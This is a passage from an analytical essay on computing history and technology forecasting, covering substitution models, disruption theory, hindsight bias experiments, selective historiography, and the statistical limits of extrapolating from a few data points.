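Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, reproduces their list of 17 substitutions. The fitted takeover times include 10.5 years for one type of steelmaking furnace to replace another and 58 years for synthetic rubber to replace natural rubber. Most of the data lie very close to the line. The main outliers are for synthetic rubber during the Second World War, when a large deliberate effort sped up the change.

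For example, their entry for plastic replacing metal in cars has a halfway point of 1981 and a takeover time of 16 years. Over those 16 years, f/(1 − f) has to rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, or a factor of 3 every four years.

| Year | f/(1 − f) | Share of plastic |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 1/9 | 10% |
| 1977 | 1/3 | 25% |
| 1981 | 1 | 50% |
| 1985 | 3 | 75% |
| 1989 | 9 | 90% |

For 1971, when Fisher and Pry published, the same line gives a share of only 6%. Nearly the whole curve was a forecast, and it was wrong, because car makers in 1989 were still building cars mainly from metal. Their case of open-hearth steel replacing Bessemer steel is far stronger evidence of a succession, because its halfway point was in 1907 and most of the replacement had already happened when they published. A replacement can still stall even if its first few small shares fall on a straight line.

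A more serious difficulty for computing is that the model doesn't distinguish succession from addition. Peterka stresses that it follows market share and leaves out total production, which outside influences disturb much more. This accounts for much of the regularity of the curves, but it also means that a new technology's share can rise while use of the old one stays the same. Suppose 100 million people own a PC and nobody owns a smartphone. Some years later, the same 100 million own a PC and 900 million people own a smartphone. The smartphone's share of devices has gone from zero to 90%, which completes a takeover by Fisher and Pry's definition, even though nobody has given up a PC.

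Someone also has to decide which products satisfy the same need. Stapp reproduces one chart in which Microsoft comes to dominate the PC market by the late 1980s, and another in which its share collapses after smartphones arrive. The second chart also counts smartphones and tablets as personal computers. Microsoft's share can fall this way even if it sells as many copies of Windows as before. Whether the fall matters depends on whether a phone and a PC do the same job. The share data cannot settle this question, because whoever draws the chart has to answer it first.

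Robinson, in *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution and Technological Change*, objects more generally that simple models of competition mislead because technologies also complement each other and develop together. For example, the web ended Microsoft's control over what programmers wrote for, but it also gave ordinary households their first strong reason to buy a computer. Evans estimates that the number of PCs grew from perhaps 100 million in 1995, three-quarters of them in offices, to 1.5 billion by 2020. A model that treated the web and the PC as rivals for a fixed market would have predicted a fall in the number of PCs.

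Peterka's model extends Fisher and Pry's to any number of competing technologies, but he points out that it cannot forecast new ones. A forecaster has to add each one by hand, using an estimate of its costs. Even if share curves for the cloud and the phone fit well, they could not have shown Thompson that no other technology would follow.

### Successive generations of one product

John Norton and Frank Bass allowed for a growing market in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations* (1987). They started from a model that Bass had published in 1969, in which some people buy a new product on their own initiative and others buy it because earlier buyers have done so. If p measures the strength of the first tendency and q the strength of the second, the fraction of potential buyers who have adopted the product after t years is

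F(t) = (1 − e^−(p+q)t) / (1 + (q/p) e^−(p+q)t)

Norton and Bass then let a second generation draw on two sources of demand, the first generation's customers and uses that only the newer product can serve:

Old shipments = m₁F₁(1 − F₂)

New shipments = F₂(m₂ + m₁F₁)

The full market for the old generation is m₁, and m₂ is the extra market the new one opens. F₁ and F₂ are the fractions that have adopted each generation since its launch. Suppose an old memory chip has reached its full market of 100 million a year and the new chip adds uses worth another 50 million. When F₂ reaches 0.4, manufacturers ship 60 million of each a year. Of the new chips, 40 million replace old ones and 20 million go to new uses. Fisher and Pry's method would show only that the new chip had half the market.

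Norton and Bass applied the model to shipments of semiconductor memory. They estimated its parameters from part of the data and then projected shipments for later periods, which is a harder test than fitting a curve to all the data. Memory suits the model very well because one chip that stores 64 kilobits can replace four that store 16.

But in the model, every succession eventually runs to completion. F₂ rises towards 1, so old shipments fall towards zero. If it were fitted to PCs and smartphones, it would forecast that PCs eventually disappear, whether or not people were giving them up. The model also combines two groups of buyers that *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* separates: people who own the old generation and switch, and people who never owned it and go straight to the new one. In the example, either group could have bought the 40 million chips that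 replace old ones.

In *Timing, Diffusion and Substitution of Successive Generations*, Vijay Mahajan and Eitan Muller extend Bass's model in a similar way and apply it to IBM mainframes. They distinguish four generations: machines built from vacuum tubes, those built from transistors, the System/360 family with its integrated circuits, and the System/370 family with silicon chips. Their model fits the growth of all four well, and it implies that IBM introduced the 360 and 370 families too late. These successions all took place within one class of computer, which the usual list of eras counts as a single entry.

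### Whether performance curves cross only once

Performance is another kind of evidence. In *Mobile, ecosystems and the death of PCs* (2015), Evans wrote that each generation of technology develops along an S-curve. His example is the Republic Rainbow, an aircraft from the end of the Second World War that is still the fastest piston-engined machine of its size. It was better than the jets of its day, but piston engines had little room left to improve and jets were just beginning to develop. He thought PCs were in the Rainbow's position in 2015, with the curve for mobile devices about to cross theirs.

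Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested this picture in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), using performance data on 14 technologies in four markets: computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. The results did not support a single S-curve. Performance tended to improve in irregular steps, with long flat periods followed by jumps. The paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes did not cross at all. Sood and Tellis also criticised earlier work for circular definitions. If "mature" means that a technology's curve has flattened, then mature technologies have flat curves by definition.

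Fourteen technologies from four related markets are a small sample, and buyers care about more than one measure of performance. Still, the findings suggest that a flat stretch in performance doesn't show that a technology has reached its limit, because another jump may follow. They also suggest that a new technology that has just overtaken an old one may fall behind again.

The performance curves of two technologies sometimes cross only once. By Bell's account, CMOS microprocessors began well behind the faster bipolar circuits used in minicomputers, mainframes and supercomputers, but they improved more quickly, caught up by about 1990 and kept the lead. Bell could also point to a cause, the much faster rise in the density of CMOS chips, so his case is stronger than one based only on the shape of the curves.

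### The record of disruption theory

Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation offers a reason why established companies lose when technologies change. Every's *Disrupting Disruption Pt. 2* explains that products tend to improve beyond what customers need. A simpler or cheaper product, often built from standard parts, then becomes good enough and takes customers, starting at the low end of the market. Bell used the theory to explain how classes of computer die out.

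Thompson accepts most of Christensen's theory of disruption but thinks it fails for goods that people buy for themselves. He argues that ease of use can never be too good, which would explain why cheaper Android phones did not displace the iPhone, as Christensen had expected them to. Every objects that nobody values anything without limit. Hardly anyone would buy a phone that was ten times better if it also cost ten times as much, about $10,000. On this view, the iPhone survived because even the best phones still fell short of what people wanted, and disruption could come later. But this defence sets no date after which the iPhone's survival would show that the theory had failed.

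In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory on 77 examples from two of Christensen's books by questioning 79 experts on the industries concerned. The theory requires that the established companies were steadily improving their products, had gone beyond what customers needed, could have responded but failed to, and foundered as a result. Only seven cases (9%) met all four conditions, a poor result given that Christensen had picked the examples himself.

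Christensen, Michael Raynor and Rory McDonald defended the theory in the *Harvard Business Review* at the end of the same year. They complained that people used "disruption" for any upheaval in an industry. They also said the definition didn't require success, so a newcomer could follow a disruptive path and still fail. This is a fair answer to anyone who counts surviving incumbents as refutations, and King and Baatartogtokh did set a strict standard by requiring all four conditions at once. But the defence makes the theory less useful for identifying successions, because showing that a newcomer was disruptive doesn't show that it displaced the older product.

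### Which pairs were successions

To show convincingly that one technology succeeded another, we need evidence that both did the same job, that use of the older one fell in absolute terms, and that the newer one took over the job. The older technology does not have to vanish. Evans points out that in 2020 the United Kingdom's sales tax system still ran on a VAX, a Digital Equipment machine from the minicomputer era, but that isn't evidence that minicomputers were thriving.

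| Earlier technology | Later technology | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar circuits | CMOS microprocessors | Succession | Manufacturers rebuilt every class of computer around CMOS |
| Minicomputer | Shared machines built from microprocessors | Succession | The newer machines displaced minicomputers from about 1990 |
| Workstation (a powerful computer for one engineer) | PC | Succession | Cheap PCs drove out virtually all workstations |
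| Smartphones designed before 2007 | iPhone and Android phones | Succession | Nokia, Palm, RIM and Microsoft all failed to make the change |
| Mainframe | PC | Mostly addition | Installed mainframe capacity grew more than tenfold after 2000 |
| PC | Smartphone | Mostly addition | About 1.5 billion PCs existed in both 2015 and 2020 |

Where one technology clearly succeeded another, the two had similar purposes. Most of these successions are missing from the usual list of computing eras. The machines on that list differed enough that older and newer ones both remained useful.

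Evans describes the office of 1960, where rows of clerks with electromechanical adding machines did the work of a spreadsheet. A decade later, the company had replaced the adding machines with a mainframe. The PC replaced the mainframe only in part. It took over much of the small-scale interactive work that people had done at terminals and created new work in homes and offices, but banks and governments kept their large central systems.

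Evans measures the installed base of mainframes by its capacity in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. By that measure it grew tenfold over twenty years, or about 12% a year. If each mainframe became thirty times as fast over the same period, ten times the capacity would need only a third as many machines. So the figure is good evidence that companies gave mainframes more work, but it doesn't show that they bought more machines. Mainframes' share of all computing almost certainly fell, because PCs were multiplying and getting faster too.

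Bell seems to disagree with Evans, since he has microprocessor-based machines displacing mainframes around 1995, but he is writing about mainframes built from bipolar circuits. IBM switched to CMOS in the 1990s and went on selling mainframes that could run its customers' old programs, so the mainframe survived the replacement of its circuits. Evans observes that innovation, investment and new companies all moved from the mainframe to the PC. This shift in the industry's attention is the kind of succession that best supports Thompson's line.

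Whether the smartphone succeeded the PC depends on the measure used. Evans's two essays give enough figures to calculate the smartphone's share in several ways.

| Measure | PCs | Smartphones | Smartphone share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in 2015 | 1 for every 5 smartphones | 5 for every PC | 83% |
| Devices in 2020, all PCs | 1.5 billion | 4 billion | 73% |
| Devices in 2020, consumer PCs only | 0.7 billion | 4 billion | 85% |

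The rise in the smartphone's share did not come from a collapse in PCs, even though all three shares look like a takeover well under way. Evans put the number of PCs at about 1.5 billion in both 2015 and 2020. Thompson made a similar observation in 2014, writing that PC usage had stayed mostly static and that most of the time people spent on mobile devices was extra. These are round estimates and could hide a modest decline, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that phone buyers were getting rid of their computers.

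They are compatible with a less visible kind of replacement. The number of PCs grew fifteenfold after 1995 and then stopped growing, and some of the people who bought smartphones might otherwise have bought their first PC. In 2008, Bell predicted that a phone-sized device would become the personal computer of most of the roughly four billion people who didn't have a PC. These people belong to the group who skip a generation. Nobody can count the PCs they would have bought, so this part of the succession can only be estimated.

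Some tasks did move from the PC to the phone. Bell expected phones to take over email and web browsing, which he thought were the most common uses of a PC and often the only ones. Evans noted in 2015 that most people picked up a smartphone even when a laptop was within reach, and that most internet use on mobile devices was over wifi. So people were not using phones only when they were away from their desks. The phone had succeeded the PC for reading messages and looking things up, but writing a long report or building a large spreadsheet was still easier with a keyboard and a big screen.

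Evans predicted that mobile would also spread to the desktop and the data centre because it sold in so much greater volume. By "mobile" he meant ARM processors (a low-power design that nearly all phones use) together with Apple's and Google's phone software. This has partly happened in PCs. In late 2020 Apple began selling Macs with ARM-based processors that it had developed from those in the iPhone. These Macs still had a keyboard, a large screen and the Mac operating system, so counting PCs would not have revealed the change.

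## How hindsight makes a path look inevitable

Anyone who judges today whether the phone succeeded the PC already knows that the phone caught on. People in 1966 or 1995 had to guess, and many expected something else. Knowing the outcome can distort a history told in stages. Readers may overrate how predictable the outcome was. Historians may pick stages because they lead to the present, and may leave out technologies that failed or that continued without much attention. These errors can occur separately and need different remedies.

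### Experiments on hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overrate how predictable it was. Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 article *Hindsight ≠ foresight* describes the experiments that started research on it. In one, 100 students in Jerusalem read a short passage about the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men but were fighting in mountains that suited them, while the older British commanders were used to war in the plains. The students then assigned probabilities adding up to 100% to four possible outcomes.

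One group of 20 read only the passage. Four other groups read an extra sentence that gave one of the outcomes as the true one, so three of these groups received false information. (The British won.)

| Outcome | Average probability from students told no outcome | Average probability from students told this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
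| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases from psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons of the kind shown in the table, the probability students gave to the reported outcome rose, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. True and false reports both raised it, so the students had not simply noticed a clue to the real result in the passage.

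Knowing the outcome also affected which facts the students thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who knew no outcome gave this fact 4.3 on average, those told of a British victory gave it 5.8, and those told of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.1. Something similar can happen with computing. The time-sharing typewriters of the 1960s look like an important clue to people who know about the cloud, but in 1985, when PCs were common, they looked obsolete.

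A higher estimate after the event can be reasonable. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. If two of the first four draws are red and two are blue, a sensible estimate of the chance of blue on the next draw is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, the urn probably holds more blue balls than red, and the chance of blue was probably above 50% all along. The students may have learned about colonial wars in the same way.

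Fischhoff's second experiment makes this explanation less likely. He told 80 students an outcome but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of people who hadn't been told. Students also failed to set the knowledge aside in a third experiment, when he asked them to guess the answers of other students who had not heard the outcome. The gap there was 8.7 points.

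Fischhoff and Beyth then tested memory. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, for example that he would meet Mao at least once. Later, without warning, the researchers asked them to recall their estimates. For events that the students believed had happened, most remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. After two weeks, 67% of students erred mostly in this direction, and after three to six months, 84% did. The tendency to remember giving lower probabilities to events they thought had not happened was much weaker, and could have been chance.

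The students' original forecasts had been fairly good, but about 10% of the events they had called impossible happened, as far as they knew. When they later recalled their forecasts, they remembered hardly any case in which an event they had called unlikely had happened. A forecaster who remembers past forecasts this way gets little warning that the next one may also fail.

### How large the effect is

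Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found an effect between small and moderate. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) covered 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and rating it as likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) covered 95 studies and found that the average estimates of people who knew the outcome and people who didn't differed by 0.39 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of those who don't. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two results are close.

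Direct replications of Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online collection of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a difference of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant effect. Pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. The other failure may come from the same data, since it and Seda's study both tested for depressive symptoms and their summaries share a nearly identical sentence. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found the effect both when the same people judged a case twice and when different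 groups judged it. The effect is probably real, but its size in any one setting is hard to predict.

"Inevitable" is also too strong a word for most of what these experiments measured. Only 2.1% of Fischhoff's students gave the reported outcome a probability of 100%. The review *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) distinguishes three effects, which are misremembering one's own forecast, believing that the event had to happen, and believing that one could have foreseen it. These effects can move in opposite directions. In the 2021 study *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their forecasts shifted towards the outcome as usual, but they rated the outcome as less inevitable and less foreseeable after learning it than before.

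So hindsight bias of the usual size cannot fully explain why computing seems to have been bound to arrive at the phone and the cloud. If well-informed people in 1995 would have given that outcome a 20% chance, a shift of ten points would make it look 30% likely in retrospect. But the effect may be larger for a familiar history than for an unfamiliar 150-word passage. Roese and Vohs report that better stories produce more hindsight bias, and that even a surprising outcome comes to seem predictable once people find a neat explanation for it. A list of three machines, each closer to the user than the one before, provides a very neat explanation. Meuer (2022) reports finding hindsight bias in Wikipedia articles, so written histories can pass it on to their readers.

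### Stages chosen because they lead to the present

Historians had complained about this well before psychologists measured it. In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, the Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield (1931) attacked the habit of sorting people of the past into those who helped progress and those who hindered it, according to how much their ideas resemble modern ones. He named the habit after the Whigs, the English party that had championed Parliament against the Crown. A historian with this habit may draw a line from Martin Luther through a long succession of Whigs to modern liberty. Butterfield called this line "merely a mental trick", which the historian comes to mistake for a line of causes.

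His objection is more about selection than probability. Someone who writes history with the present in mind uses the present to decide what to include, so the story is bound to end there. This weakens any argument that computing has reached an endpoint, because a history selected this way will seem to reach one no matter when someone writes it. A writer in 1985 could have arranged batch processing, time-sharing and the personal computer by the number of people who shared each machine, which fell from hundreds to dozens to one. One computer per person would have looked like a natural place to stop, and the writer would have had as many stages as Thompson had in 2020.

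Butterfield instead saw the present as the product of everyone in the past, including the losing side. He thought religious liberty came out of a clash between Protestants and Catholics that often produced results neither side had wanted. The cloud has a similarly mixed origin. Its data centres are shared central machines, as the supporters of time-sharing wanted, but for years they ran mainly on processors descended from those in personal computers, which were cheap because millions of people had bought their own computers. Drawing the history as a line from one kind of machine to the next hides this, because it makes the personal computer look like a step towards the cloud, when most of its makers were trying to free people from shared machines.

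Butterfield's book has weaknesses as a guide. A 2012 column from the American Historical Association points out that he cited none of the Whig historians he criticised, so readers could not tell how common the fault was. Jardine (2003) observes that writers already had the terms "present-minded" and "present-centred" for it, and that Butterfield stretched the word "Whig" a long way, but the fault doesn't depend on its name.

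### Technologies missing from the record

Even a historian who isn't trying to tell a story that leads to the present will get a distorted picture if the records cover mainly new things that succeeded. Edgerton (2008), in *The Shock of the Old*, argues that histories of technology concentrate on the dates of inventions and first uses, and so leave out the old things people kept using and the new things that failed. Steam power, for example, is associated with the industrial revolution, but it was more important in 1900 than in 1800, even as a share of all power. Britain also burned much more coal in the 1950s than in the 1850s.

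One of Edgerton's cases shows how an omission can create a trend. In March 2004 NASA's unmanned X-43A aircraft flew for ten seconds at about Mach 7, seven times the speed of sound. A newspaper called this the result of "a century's steady advance" from the Wright brothers' seven miles an hour. Edgerton adds the X-15, a piloted rocket plane carried into the air by the same bomber, which flew between 1959 and 1968 and reached Mach 6.7. Speed seems to rise steadily over the century only if the X-15 is left out. Nearly all of the increase came before 1968, and hardly any in the following 36 years.

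Edgerton also suspects that many lists of technological eras began as forecasts. He quotes a writer who in 1948 counted three industrial revolutions and expected a fourth, based on atomic energy and supersonic flight in the stratosphere. Later histories named much the same technologies as the important ones of that period. If promoters predict an era and historians repeat the prediction, the era ends up in the record whether or not many people used the technology.

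Edgerton says little about new information technologies, as a review in Information Research notes, but his method applies to them easily. The list from mainframe to PC to phone omits minicomputers and Minitel. Minitel was a small screen and keyboard that the French telephone company gave subscribers from the early 1980s. It connected over the telephone line to directories, shops, banks and message services. Millions of homes had one, and the service ran until 2012. Minitel put shared, remote computing into ordinary homes a decade before the web did. Most American histories omit it, partly because it was French and partly because nothing descended from it.

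In their 1984 article *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the bicycle as their main case to show what a history looks like with the losing designs included. The familiar story goes from the penny-farthing, with its huge front wheel, to the low "safety" bicycle, with a chain to the back wheel. In this story, Henry Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 is the first safety bicycle, but it was a commercial failure in its own time. Meanwhile, makers sold altered high-wheelers such as the Xtraordinary and the Facile, which the familiar story leaves out or treats as oddities.

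Pinch and Bijker explain the outcome by what different groups wanted. For athletic young men, the penny-farthing was fast and its danger was part of the appeal. Many women and older men saw a machine that was hard to mount in a skirt and threw its rider head first. So the same bicycle worked well or badly depending on who judged it. The air-filled tyre, introduced in 1888, was meant to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration and laughed at the tyre until riders who used it began to win. Both groups could then accept it as a way to go faster. Pinch and Bijker say the whole process, from Lawson's machine to a settled design, took nineteen years.

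This method stops a historian from saying that the safety bicycle won because it was better, as though everyone had always agreed on what a bicycle was for. Similarly, for someone who typed email all day in 2006, a BlackBerry with a real keyboard was the better phone. But the bicycle also gives Thompson's view some support. Its design did settle, and two equal wheels with a chain to the back one have been standard for well over a century. A history that includes the losing designs shows a less direct route to the same endpoint.

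### What people expected next

In the 1960s, many experts thought the next step would be the computer utility, a company that would sell computing over wires as others sold electricity. In *The Challenge of the Computer Utility* (1966), the engineer Douglas Parkhill described a utility that would serve many distant customers at once, charge them partly by use and grow without limit as demand rose. His description fits well with what Amazon began to sell in 2006. In a 1964 magazine article, *The Computers of Tomorrow*, Martin Greenberger of MIT wrote that such a service might be as common by 2000 as the telephone was at the time. Roughly four in ten American households had Internet access in 2000, against about eight in ten with a telephone in 1964, so he was only a few years too early.

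Computing moved away from the shared utility before returning to it. The economic case for a utility rested on Grosch's law, a rule of thumb that a computer's power rose with the square of its price. A machine that cost ten times as much did a hundred times the work, so each calculation cost a tenth as much, and it made sense for everyone to share the largest machine available. Microprocessors overturned this rule by making small machines the cheapest source of computing. Companies that sold time-sharing grew through the 1970s and then lost much of their business to the personal computer. Someone who invested in a utility in 1966 would have waited most of a career for the forecast to come true.

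The best-known forecast of the 1980s came from a ten-year project that the Japanese government began in 1982 to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The name came from a history that sorted earlier computers into four generations by their circuits. The fifth would store knowledge, reason with it by formal logic on many processors at once, and converse in ordinary language. The project built working machines, but hardly anyone outside it wanted them, and ordinary computers improved quickly enough to make special hardware for logic unattractive. How historians judge the project can depend on when they write. A historian in 1995 would have called it a failure, but one writing since ChatGPT might say it anticipated today's systems, because people now converse with computers in ordinary language, though these systems learn from huge amounts of text instead of following logical rules that experts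 wrote down.

In the 1990s, several large companies expected the PC to give way to something simpler. In 1995 Larry Ellison, the head of the database company Oracle, proposed a "network computer" that would cost about $500, have no disk, and fetch its programs and files from a server. Sun and IBM built versions. But within two years ordinary PCs sold for less than $1,000, and most homes still connected to the Internet through a slow telephone modem, so a machine that could do little without a network had little appeal. Ellison was right that programs and files would move to servers, but people reached them from the PCs they already owned, and later from phones, so they didn't need a special machine.

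Others tried to build a computer that people could carry and write on. AT&T sold a pen-operated tablet with an optional cellular connection in 1993 and dropped it the following year. Apple's Newton, a handheld that tried to read its owner's handwriting, lasted from 1993 to 1998. IBM's Simon of 1994 was a mobile phone with a touchscreen, a calendar and email, and it sold about 50,000 units before IBM withdrew it. The Palm Pilot, from 1996, did sell well as an electronic organiser. In November 2001 Bill Gates predicted that the tablet PC, which ran Windows and came with a pen, would be the most popular form of PC sold in America within five years. It remained a niche product, and the iPhone later used neither a pen nor Windows.

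These forecasts partly support Thompson. People predicted both remote computing and the pocket computer long before either was common, so later writers did not invent the movement along his axes of place and time. But the forecasts also weaken his account of the middle stage. Parkhill and Greenberger roughly predicted the cloud without foreseeing the personal computer. If time-sharing alone was enough to predict the cloud, the PC was less clearly a necessary step towards it.

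These hits deserve only limited weight. Parkhill's book is famous today because the cloud exists, and Butterfield warned against searching the past in this way for a "root" or an "anticipation" of the present. A fair estimate of how foreseeable computing was would require all the forecasts of 1966, including those that no one admires now. "Computing will be available in more places" is also a forecast that could hardly fail over forty years. Forecasts of which machine would provide it and when, which were the commercially important questions, have a much worse record.

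### Selection cannot be avoided, but it can be checked

A defender of stage histories can reply that all historians select. A history of computing that mentioned every machine would be useless, and a historian who ignored everything learned since 1966 would discard evidence. Butterfield partly conceded this, writing that studying the past with reference to the present may in a sense be inescapable. A pattern can also be real even if people notice it late. Roese and Vohs describe a patient who sues her doctor for missing a tumour on an X-ray that looks normal to the eye. A later X-ray shows the tumour clearly. It would be unfair to say that the doctor should have seen it on the first X-ray, but it was already there. Similarly, computing may have followed a path that nobody could see at the time.

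This reply is a sound defense of the claim that a path existed, but it doesn't support the claim that people can see where the path leads next. If well-informed people couldn't see the path in 1966 and 1985, anyone extending it from 2020 has to explain why people can see it better now. Thompson can answer that he was describing a limit, not predicting a machine, which is fair as long as he didn't choose the limit because computing had just reached it.

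Telling historians to be careful is unlikely to help. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, although helping them reconstruct past perspectives might reduce it. Roese and Vohs are more hopeful about asking people to consider other explanations for an outcome, but Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that had tried to reduce it. A procedure that limits how historians can use their knowledge of the outcome is better protection.

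One safeguard against hindsight is to fix the criterion for a stage before listing the stages. Suppose a machine counts as a stage if a quarter of adults use one every week within a set period after its launch. The PC and the smartphone qualify, but the mainframe doesn't, since hardly anyone outside a few occupations used one in the 1960s. If the criterion is instead a large share of all spending on computers, the mainframe easily qualifies and the minicomputer may too. Either rule is defensible, but a historian could try several and keep the one that gives the expected list. The historian should therefore also test the rule on a country or period that wasn't used to choose it. Pooling many authors' lists, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil did with historical milestones, is a weaker safeguard because all the authors look back from about the same date.

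Sources from the period help if the historian samples them instead of searching them for forecasts that match what happened later. For example, one could take every forecast about the next kind of computer in the January issues of *Datamation*, an American trade magazine, for 1965, 1975, 1985 and 1995. A reader who doesn't know the study's purpose could record which machine each forecast named, its date and its reasons, along with any forecast that little would change. Parkhill's success could then be compared with the total number of forecasts, which isn't possible when his book is cited alone.

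The historian should also publish the cases left out, with a reason for each, because some omissions affect the argument more than others. The Newton and the Simon fit Thompson's line well. They were early attempts at the pocket computer, and their failure changes the date of the last stage but not the direction of the line. Minitel also fits, since it moved computing into the home. Japan's fifth-generation project does not fit, because its builders were trying to change what a computer could do, not where or when people could use one. Leaving it out makes it look as though computing had always moved only towards greater access. A forecaster in 2020 who had kept it on the list would have had at least one reminder that the next large change might be something other than wider access.

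## What a few data points can and cannot determine

A historian who took all these precautions would still end up with a short list, because computing has had few eras. Measured trends often have the same problem, since people most want to forecast a technology when it is new and has only a few years of records. With numbers, though, we can work out how much a few points can support, and this is usually much less than it appears to be on a chart.

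### How many curves fit the same points

Exactly one straight line passes through two points with different dates. Three points determine one parabola (or a line, if they lie on one), four determine one cubic, and so on. But infinitely many other curves pass through the same points, so the quantity being measured may not follow that curve.

Suppose an engineer measures a technology's performance in doublings since the first measurement, so that a value of 3 means eight times the starting level. At times 0, 1 and 2 the values are 0, 1.1 and 1.9. The parabola through these points is 1.25t − 0.15t², which peaks shortly after time 4 and gives 2.5 doublings at time 5. The expression t(t − 1)(t − 2) is zero at times 0, 1 and 2, so adding any multiple of it to the parabola gives another curve that fits the data exactly. At time 5 the expression equals 60, so adding a tenth of it raises the forecast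 from 2.5 doublings to 8.5, and subtracting a tenth lowers it to −3.5, which is less than a tenth of the starting level.

A forecaster therefore has to choose a kind of curve before the data are useful. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues note in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2023), a review of 25 studies, that success in extrapolating a trend depends on this choice. Forecasters often choose a straight line on a logarithmic scale because many technologies have improved roughly exponentially, but the evidence for that line comes from those other technologies, not from the three points. An S-curve might fit the same points just as well.

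### A very good fit to three points

Suppose the engineer settles on a straight line. The usual method, least squares, finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Here that line has a slope of 0.95 doublings per unit of time and starts at 0.05. The three points differ from it by −0.05, +0.10 and −0.05.

R-squared is the share of the variation in the values that the line accounts for. The squared misses add up to 0.015, and the squared distances of the values from their average add up to 1.82, so R-squared is 1 − 0.015/1.82, or 0.99. But a high R-squared is easy to get with few points. With two points it is always 1. If three values were pure noise, drawn independently from the same bell curve, R-squared would be above 0.5 half the time and above 0.99 about one time in sixteen. With ten such values, it would be above 0.5 only about 2% of the time.

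The number of degrees of freedom is the number of data points minus the number of quantities estimated from them. A line requires estimating two quantities, a slope and a starting level, so three points leave one degree of freedom. The engineer's estimate of the scatter around the line therefore depends only on how far the middle point lies from the line joining the other two. If the middle value had been 0.95 instead of 1.1, the fit would have been perfect and the estimated scatter zero, but nobody should conclude from this that the technology had no scatter. The actual estimate is the square root of 0.015/1, or 0.12 doublings.

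Student's t-distribution allows for the chance that the scatter only looks small by using a larger multiplier when there are fewer degrees of freedom. For a 95% range, Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution* gives 12.706 with one degree of freedom and 2.306 with eight. The standard error of the slope (its typical error) is 0.12/√2, or 0.087, and multiplying by 12.7 gives 1.10. The 95% range for the slope is therefore about −0.15 to 2.05. The data are compatible with more than two doublings per unit of time and, just barely, with a slow decline.

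A forecast is less certain still. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future value with a stated probability, and for a fitted line it extends on each side of the forecast by

multiplier × scatter × √(1 + 1/n + d²/S)

Here n is the number of points, d is the time between the average date and the forecast date, and S is the sum of the dates' squared distances from their average. The 1 allows for scatter in the future value, 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line, and d²/S for uncertainty about its slope. For time 5, the square root is √(1 + 1/3 + 16/2), or 3.06. The forecast is 4.8 doublings, with an interval from about 0.05 to 9.55 doublings. That is growth by a factor of about 1.03 to about 750, so an investor could not tell whether to expect almost no progress or enough to transform an industry.

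More data points help a great deal. The table assumes equally spaced points, a scatter of 0.12 doublings in every case, and a forecast three steps beyond the last point.

| Points | Degrees of freedom | Multiplier | Slope, ± | Forecast, ± doublings | Forecast, as a factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12.706 | 1.10 | 4.75 | 27 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.303 | 0.24 | 1.21 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.182 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 1.7 |
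| 10 | 8 | 2.306 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 1.3 |

Going from three points to ten makes the interval about 12.6 times narrower, and most of that gain comes from the fourth point. A factor of 5.5 comes from the smaller multiplier, because ten points show the scatter much better than three. The remaining factor of 2.3 comes mainly from the longer record.

No particular number of data points is enough for every purpose. The textbook section *Forecasting very short time series* rejects the popular minimum of 30 and says the number needed depends on how many quantities the forecaster has to estimate and how noisy the data are. The best check on a forecasting method is an out-of-sample test, which tries the method on data not used to fit it, but R-bloggers' *Fitting models to short time series* notes that a short series has no points to spare for one.

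### When each value starts from the last

Even these wide intervals are too narrow for most technologies, because the calculation assumes that each year's deviation from the trend line is independent of the year before. Deviations often persist. A factory that finds a cheaper process this year will still have it next year, and a plant that closes after an accident may take years to replace.

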